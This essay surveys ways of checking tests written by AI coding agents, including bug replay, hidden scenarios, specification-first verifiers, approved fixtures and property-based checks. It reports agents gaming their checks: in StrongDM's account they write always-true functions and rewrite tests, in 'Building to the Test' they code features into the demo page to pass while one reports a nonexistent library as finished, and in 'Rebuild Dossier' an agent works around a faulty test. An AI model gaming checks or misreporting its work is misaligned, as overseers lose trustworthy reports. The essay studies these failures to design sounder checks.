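### Replaying known bugs

A project's history contains faults that people have already found and fixed. A team can reintroduce one by reverting its fix in the current program, then run the tests on both versions. A test that passes with the fix and fails without it has detected the fault.

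Suppose the shop once wrongly charged a $5 fee on a $50 order, and a programmer fixed the bug. To replay the bug, the team puts the old comparison back in a copy of the program and runs the tests on both versions. The tests at $20 and $80 pass on both, so they miss the bug. The test that expects the correct fee at $50 passes on the fixed version and fails on the buggy one. A test that requires a $5 fee at $50 does the opposite, so replay exposes it as enforcing the bug, even though mutation testing gave it a perfect score.

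A history of reported bugs can show whether a test suite catches mistakes that somebody has already found. It leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed, and an agent may make different mistakes from the people who wrote the earlier code.

*Before You Scale AI-Written Testing* describes how a software vendor used replay to evaluate AI-written tests on its own product. The vendor tested whether an agent writes better tests from a detailed specification of each test or from a one-line description. Some agents could read the source code, while others could only run the program. From more than 200 fixed bugs, the evaluators found two they could restore cleanly, one for each of two requirements. The first bug broke two of the behaviours its requirement called for, and the second broke one.

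| What the agent had | Broken behaviours detected, requirement A | Requirement B | Other real bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and detailed specifications | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 2 |
| Source code and one-line descriptions | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| Detailed specifications only | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |
| One-line descriptions only | 0 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 |

The evaluation covered about 50 tests from one mid-tier model, with one run per condition, so it can't show which kind of instruction is generally better. It does show that a test suite's appearance can be misleading. For requirement A, a suite of twenty tests and a suite of five both looked professional and passed on the released product, but only one of them detected the restored bug. Some detailed specifications had led the agent to test a form of output that the bug didn't affect.

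None of the tests required the buggy behavior of a restored bug, even when the agent wrote them while reading the faulty source code. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which models copied faults from code. But these agents were given written requirements and told to report any disagreement between the requirements and the product. Konstantinou and colleagues' models also had descriptions and still did worse when they saw the code, so the instruction to report disagreements may matter, but two bugs are far too few to establish that.

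Restoring an old bug takes care, because undoing the fix did not change the program's behaviour for about half the candidates the evaluators tried. Testing against a bug that a programmer is fixing now is much easier, because the main branch still contains it. The new test should fail on that branch for the expected reason, not because a package is missing, and pass on the fixed version.

### What agents' tests look like in open-source projects

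All these methods run the tests. *Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) instead used a program to read the text of 179,732 test files from agents' pull requests and 24,941 from people's. Among the assertions the program recognized, about 86% of the agents' and 88% of the people's were strong, which mostly meant that they checked a specific value or error. Agents used zero as an input more than twice as often (27.7% compared with 11.2%) and also tested missing values and empty lists more often. Agents' files contained more signs of possible flakiness, such as random values and files on disk. A flaky test may pass one time and fail the next without any change to the code.

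The comparison of assertions is unreliable, as Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge. Their program couldn't read assertions in the style of pytest, a popular Python testing tool, such as `assert delivery_fee(50) == 0`. It found assertions in only 7% of the files written by people and 16% of those written by agents. It also reported that neither group tested a negative number, which is almost certainly a mistake. The program looked for −1 as a single value, but Python's parser stores it as a minus sign applied to 1. Although the researchers planned to run suspicious tests 100 times each, they report only the warning signs of flakiness, not how many tests were flaky.

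Even an accurate count would be weak evidence of whether the tests catch faults. A test that requires a $5 fee on a $50 order has a strong assertion by this definition, but the program wouldn't count the order as an edge case. It looked for a fixed list of values, such as zero and an empty string, and 50 is a boundary only in this shop.

### Coverage and mutation scores on model-written code

Hamidi and colleagues tested whether the usual measures help choose good tests when a model has written both the program and the tests. They picked tests at random from each pool of model-written tests and kept those that raised line coverage, until the selection covered as much as the whole pool. They repeated this 100 times for each of their 6,066 faults, then did the same with branch coverage and the mutation score.

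| Tests chosen to maximize | Faults triggered | Faults detected |
|---|---|---|
| Line coverage | 32.9% | About 1% to 2% |
| Branch coverage | 38.9% | About 1% to 2% |
| Mutation score | 32.2% | About 1% to 2% |

The choice of measure made little difference, although mutation testing takes far more computation. When the number of tests was limited, choosing them by any of the three measures was at best slightly better than choosing at random.

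The detection rates are so low partly because the researchers dropped 43,272 of their 73,785 faulty programs (59%) as too easy to catch, and partly because of the wrong expected values described earlier. Choosing tests by coverage can add a test for an order of exactly $50, but it can't correct a test that wrongly expects a $5 delivery charge for that order.

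## Ways to keep the check apart from the builder

To correct a wrong expected value, a team needs a source other than the builder's reading of the requirement. There are four main ways to arrange this, and teams can combine them:

| Arrangement | What it separates | What can still go wrong in both code and check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out scenarios | The builder can't see or edit the checks | The builder and the judge may be similar models with similar blind spots | Model use, and stand-ins for outside services |
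| Specification first | The tester can't copy from the code | Both may misread the same requirement | A second agent's work and a person's approval |
| Human-approved results | A person decides what is correct | The person may approve the program's own wrong output | Attention, at the start and after each change |
| Oracles without exact answers | Nobody supplies an answer for each input | The rule or the reference program may contain the same mistake | Finding valid rules or a reliable reference |

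### Scenarios that the builder can't see

In July 2025, StrongDM, which sells software that controls who may use a company's systems, set up a three-person team to build software without anyone writing or reviewing code by hand. McCarthy (2026) recounts in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* that the team's agents soon took shortcuts, such as writing a function that always returns "true", which is enough to pass a narrow test. The agents could also rewrite any test stored with the code.

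StrongDM's team turned to scenarios, which describe how a user would get something done with the whole system. The team often keeps them outside the codebase. For the shop, a scenario might be "A customer buys a $50 lamp and pays nothing for delivery." Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents and can respond differently each time, so a language model judges the runs. The team calls the score "satisfaction", and it is the share of all runs that would probably satisfy the user.

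An average like this can hide a rule that always fails. Suppose simulated customers place 1,000 orders, and ten of them come to exactly $50. If the shop overcharges those ten and handles the rest correctly, satisfaction is 99%. Only a separate score for each scenario would reveal the problem.

The software also has to work with other companies' services, so the team had agents build clones of Okta, which manages employees' logins, and of Jira, Slack and three Google services. The clones have no usage limits or fees, so the team can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to test on the real services. Willison (2026) explains in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software* that the agents worked from each service's public documentation. The clones also had to work with popular client libraries, the ready-made code that programmers use to connect to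 the services.

Willison, a programmer who visited the team in October 2025, compares the hidden scenarios to testing by an outside quality team, which he calls "an expensive but highly effective way" to check software. His main reservation is the price. McCarthy suggests spending at least $1,000 a day on model use for each engineer, and Willison would find the method far less interesting if it added $20,000 a month per engineer.

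Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* objects that the same class of technology writes the code and decides whether it works, so the builder and the checker may miss the same fault. It also asks who is responsible for a failure when no person has reviewed the code or built the clones.

The judge's blind spots matter less when the scenario is precise. If the scenario specifies free delivery, the judge only has to check the receipt for a delivery charge, which an ordinary assertion could also do. The judge has to decide what a fair delivery fee is if the scenario specifies only that checkout should go smoothly, and it may well accept $5. A team can check the judge by having people rate a sample of runs before they see its verdicts.

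The client libraries provide a partial check on the clones, because StrongDM's agents didn't write them. A library would probably report an error if a clone left out a field. It might not detect a difference in timing, such as a clone removing a dismissed employee's access immediately when the real service takes several minutes. To find such differences, the team would have to run some scenarios on the real service too. McCarthy's account shows that a small team can work this way, but it gives no results from checks of the judge or the clones and no count of faults that reached customers, so it doesn't show how reliable the software is.

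StrongDM's *Techniques* describes treating the code as opaque and judging it only by its external behaviour, so no one reads it for faults that the scenarios miss. That is a considerable risk for security software, where an attacker may do things that no scenario includes.

### What a builder learns from a hidden test

Hiding a test's code from the builder isn't enough if the builder can keep running the test. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two agents to rebuild an interactive web table as a reusable library in another programming framework. The researchers wrote 222 browser tests that compared the new table with the original. Since a library has no page of its own, the tests ran on a demonstration page that was supposed to use it. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

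Without the tests, the agents built real but incomplete libraries that passed 148 to 189 tests. With the tests, 11 of the 12 runs passed 221 or 222, and in the twelfth the agent never ran them. But in 7 of those 11 runs, the agent had written at least one of four main functions, such as sorting, directly into the demonstration page, and the library's own version was missing or unused. One agent reported a finished library when it had delivered a single 1,758-line file for the page and no library.

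To confirm this, Ma and colleagues disabled the library's code for resizing columns in one of these runs, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a run where the page really used the library, the same change made 12 of the 29 fail.

The feedback did help in the other four runs, which passed every test with a working library. With one task and two agents, the experiment can't show how common the problem is. But the tests were accurate and the agents couldn't read them, so even both precautions together don't guarantee that a high-scoring agent delivered what the user requested. A team should keep some checks whose results the builder never receives, as SpecBench did, and at least one should use the product as a customer would, which here would mean installing the library in a new page.

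Error messages can reveal more than test names do. SWE-InfraBench's full test output often contained the expected value. *Rebuild Dossier* (2026), which describes a tool for rebuilding existing applications, found that even a held-out test could leak its expected text in its error message.

### Writing the tests from the specification first

Sion and April propose that people approve a Verification Contract before any code exists. For each requirement, the contract lists guarantees, which are claims that a test could disprove, and the evidence that the team will need before release. An agent may draft it, but a person has to approve it. An entry for the delivery rule could look like this:

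```text
REQ-4   Orders of $50 or more ship free. Smaller orders pay $5.

The guarantees are that delivery is free for an order of exactly $50.00 (G4.1), costs $5.00 for an order of $49.99 (G4.2), and is free for every order above $50.00 (G4.3).

Evidence
  E4.a  Tests of orders at $49.99, $50.00 and $50.01
  E4.b  A test of many random totals above $50.00
  E4.c  The tests detect every mutant of the threshold

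Open question
  Does the $50 count before or after a coupon?
```

The verifier receives the specification, the contract and the names of the functions it can call, but not the code inside them. It writes its tests, and the team freezes them. The verifier may read the program and add more tests only after that, and it can't change the frozen ones. In Sion and April's experiment, 27 of the 220 detections came only from the tests written before the verifier saw the code, and 7 came only from the later ones.

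When a test fails, the builder receives a counterexample instead of the test:

```text
Order total:   $50.00
Delivery fee:  $5.00
Violates:      G4.1
```

The builder could still write a special case for $50, but it doesn't know which other totals the tests cover. The verifier doesn't suggest a repair, because Sion and April think a verifier that fixes code becomes a second builder.

The verifier can be wrong too, so the builder is allowed to reject a counterexample that contradicts the specification. This helped with tests that the researchers' program couldn't run, where one builder identified the cause and left its code unchanged. None of the builders broke a correct program because of a mistaken counterexample. Only 0.7% to 2.3% of the verifiers' tests actually had a wrong expected result.

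Writing tests from the specification alone used about 67,000 tokens per run. The verifiers in the experiment worked directly from the specification, so the contract remains untested.

In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, a separate agent writes the acceptance criteria from the rest of the specification before any game exists.

### How well models work out expected results

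Specification-first testing depends on whether a model can turn a requirement into correct expected results. Ma and Eisty (2026) tested this in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, using ten real bugs from a Java library. For each bug, they wrote a plain-language requirement based on the developers' fix and asked five models to write code to compute the correct result. The models saw the requirement and the function's name and format, but not the program or any examples.

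Judged against the researchers' own reading of the requirements, the best model, DeepSeek-V3, was right on 89% of test cases on average, and the weakest, Mistral-7B, on 66%. Accuracy depended heavily on the type of rule. Every model handled a time-zone rule perfectly, but all of them struggled with one that involved counting the digits in a number. Four of the five models agreed more often with the requirement than with the program, as one would hope from testers that hadn't seen the code. The study is only a pilot, with ten bugs from one library, and its models are old or small by late-2026 standards.

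Newer models do better at this, but they leave out many tests. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, gave six agents detailed specifications of 165 open-source programs and asked for complete test suites. On average, 88% of the agents' tests passed on the correct program. The researchers also made about 74 mutants of each program, each breaking one requirement:

| Model | Tests that pass on the correct program | Mutants detected | Cost per suite |
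|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | $10.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | $2.18 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | $1.63 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | $0.89 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | $0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | $0.03 |

These mutants were unusually hard to detect. Nearly three quarters of them made only one test fail in the reference suite, which typically had several hundred tests, so the agents would probably detect a larger share of ordinary faults. The agents' scores didn't rise when they were also given the working program, which showed them the correct answers. Their weakness was mostly in failing to try the right inputs. For example, one command had to accept several files, and a mutant ignored all but the first. GPT-5.6 Sol tested the command with a single file and missed the fault.

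Egashira and colleagues had refined the specifications until few failures came from unclear wording. Requirements in ordinary work are vaguer, so agents would probably get more expected results wrong. For the shop, a person could make up for the missing inputs by listing the $50 order in the contract.

### Results that a person approves

A person can also supply the expected result directly. ACCU's *UI Development with BDD and Approval Testing* explains how this works in approval testing, which is much older than coding agents. Someone checks a program's output by hand the first time, and a tool stores it and compares later outputs with it. *TDD inside the agent loop* describes a version for agents that Ivett Ördög calls Approved Scenarios. Each application gets its own test runner, which displays scenarios in a form that its users can understand. Once a person has confirmed a scenario, the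 runner saves the result, and a person must approve any later difference.

*Approved Fixtures*, which documents the same basic pattern, puts the input and the expected result in one readable file. A programmer checks the runner once, and after that people review only these files. If an agent changed the shop's threshold, the owner would see this:

```diff
  Order total:  $50.00
- Delivery fee: $0.00
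+ Delivery fee: $5.00
```

The owner can reject a change from $0.00 to $5.00 without reading Python. This works only if the agent can't approve the change itself. In *Approved Fixtures*, the runner writes the new results into the files, so an agent that can merge its own changes could make that replacement without anyone reviewing it.

The first approval can also let an error through. If the runner displays a wrong fee of "$5.00" for a $50 order, and the owner clicks through a long list without checking it, the wrong fee becomes the approved result. It would be safer for the owner to enter the expected fee before seeing what the program returns.

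*A Harness for Behaviour* (Vaccari, 2026) recommends putting most tests in tables of data, because that makes it easier to spot when an agent has changed one. The agent builds the runner and drafts the table, and a person checks and completes it. In one example, very close to the shop's rule, the sentence above the table gives premium customers free shipping on large orders, except for oversized items. But in the table, a standard customer with a €120 order and a premium customer with a €40 order also get free shipping. Either the sentence is incomplete or those rows are wrong. A programmer working from the sentence alone could easily have missed this, but anyone who knows the business can look at the table and settle it.

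The evidence for this method consists of practitioners' reports. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* (2026) reports that colleagues at Thoughtworks get good results with approved fixtures but use them only where they fit. It calls the pattern "not a wholesale answer". The pattern suits fees and receipts better than a page that looks slightly different on every screen.

### Checks that need no exact answer

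Sometimes nobody can supply the correct output for every input, but people know some facts about it. Property-based testing starts with a statement that must hold for all inputs and uses a tool to generate many inputs in search of one that breaks it. Metamorphic testing uses a relation that describes how the output should change when the input changes. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces metamorphic testing to a 1998 proposal and notes that one relation can be used to check any number of generated tests. Differential testing runs two programs on the same input and compares their outputs.

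Suppose the owner has settled the open question, and coupons come off before the shop works out delivery. A $60 order with a $10 coupon should then cost the same as a $50 order without one. The Python tool Hypothesis can test this relation on many orders:

```python
from hypothesis import given, strategies as st

@given(goods=st.integers(10, 500), coupon=st.integers(1, 10))
def test_coupon_acts_like_a_lower_price(goods, coupon):
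    assert amount_to_pay(goods, coupon) == amount_to_pay(goods - coupon, 0)
```

The table applies all three kinds of check to the $60 order with the $10 coupon, where the customer should pay $50. One faulty program deducts the coupon twice and charges $45. The other has the wrong threshold and charges $55.

| Check | Coupon deducted twice | Wrong threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Property: nobody pays less than the price minus the coupon | Detected, $45 is below $50 | Missed |
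| Relation: the bill matches that of a $50 order without a coupon | Detected, $45 and $50 differ | Missed, both are $55 |
| Comparison with the shop's old, correct checkout | Detected, $45 and $50 differ | Detected, $55 and $50 differ |

The property and the relation miss the wrong threshold because neither mentions $50. Someone could add the property that orders of $50 or more ship free, but that repeats the original requirement, which an agent could misread again. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026) identifies the same weakness in metamorphic testing generally, where people or programs often guess the relations and may get them wrong.

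Agents have found real bugs this way. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had Claude Opus 4.1 look for properties in 100 Python packages. The agent read the documentation and code, and was told to test only properties explicitly claimed for the package. One property was that samples from a certain distribution in NumPy, a numerical library, are never negative. The agent found that rounding errors sometimes made them negative, and the maintainers accepted a fix.

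The agent filed 984 reports. Maaz and colleagues checked 50 by hand and judged 56% to be valid bugs and 32% worth reporting. They estimate the cost at about $10 per valid bug, which is probably too low because they drew the sample from the better-scoring 80% of reports. Some false alarms were behaviour the developers had intended. For example, the agent reported a function that calculates the date of Easter because the result wasn't always a Sunday, and the maintainers replied that this was due to a difference between calendars.

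A trusted program is a much stronger oracle. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how agents translated CompCert, a C compiler with a mathematical proof of correctness, into the language Lean. The translation has its own proof, but that proof relies on the translation's own definitions of how programs behave, so it can't show that the agents copied those definitions correctly. The team therefore compared the two compilers' internal code after each of nine stages and found it identical for all 18,807 programs in the main comparison. This is better evidence than matching final results, because a compiler with a badly translated stage can still produce programs that work.

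The same method can expose weak checks. *Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (2026) compared the output of eleven translation systems with the original programs. All eleven had released defective translations, 86 of which had passed the systems' own checks. One system's checker had recorded 90 passes without reaching the assertion.

Most new software has no trusted original to compare it with. Monperrus's agent compared parts of its operating system's tools with existing ones, but Monperrus wanted the finished system to work without the existing tools. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) warns that comparison can also reject a valid alternative, for instance when the requirement allows several outputs. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the difference matters when outputs differ.

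### Whether people can keep up

Agents write tests faster than people can read them, and people often don't try to. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) reports a study of two coding assistants in which eleven participants said they didn't always engage with the generated tests. One found them too verbose, and another saw them as a way for the agent to check itself. Five participants did use the tests to decide what to try by hand.

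This is a strong argument against asking people to approve test code. It is weaker against contracts and tables, because their size depends on the number of rules, not the length of the program. The delivery rule needs three or four rows, however many lines of code implement it. Sion and April would also ask for more evidence where a mistake could do more harm, so a rule about who can read private documents would get more attention than one about formatting.

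A small change can still require many approvals. If 200 approved files contain the line "Delivery fee" and an agent renames it "Shipping fee", all 200 need approval, and the owner could easily miss the one file where the amount also changed. Keeping the page's wording out of the files avoids this problem. But nobody has shown that people make better release decisions from contracts and reports than from ordinary test results, and Sion and April call for a study of that.

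### When the specification is wrong

If the owner meant "$50 or more" but wrote "more than $50", a hidden scenario, a frozen test and the builder's own test could all wrongly require the $5 fee at exactly $50. *Harness engineering for coding agent users* says that no automatic check can establish correctness if people never clearly specified what they wanted. A faulty test can cause a similar problem. In *Rebuild Dossier*, one test typed into a page before it was ready and lost the input. The agent worked around the web framework to make the test pass, although no real user had the problem.

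Some arrangements are more likely than others to expose the owner's mistake. A builder that tests its own code has little reason to raise it. A table with a row for exactly $50 shows the owner what the sentence means for a customer, and a comparison with the old checkout would reveal that the fee had changed. The specification-first verifiers in Sion and April's study raised at least one open question in 91% of runs, but none asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which is the open question in the study's own sample contract.

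Some mistakes will become visible only after release, so Sion and April want incidents to lead to new guarantees or open questions in the contract. If a customer complained about paying $5 on a $50 order, the owner would first correct the requirement, and the verifier would then write new tests from it.
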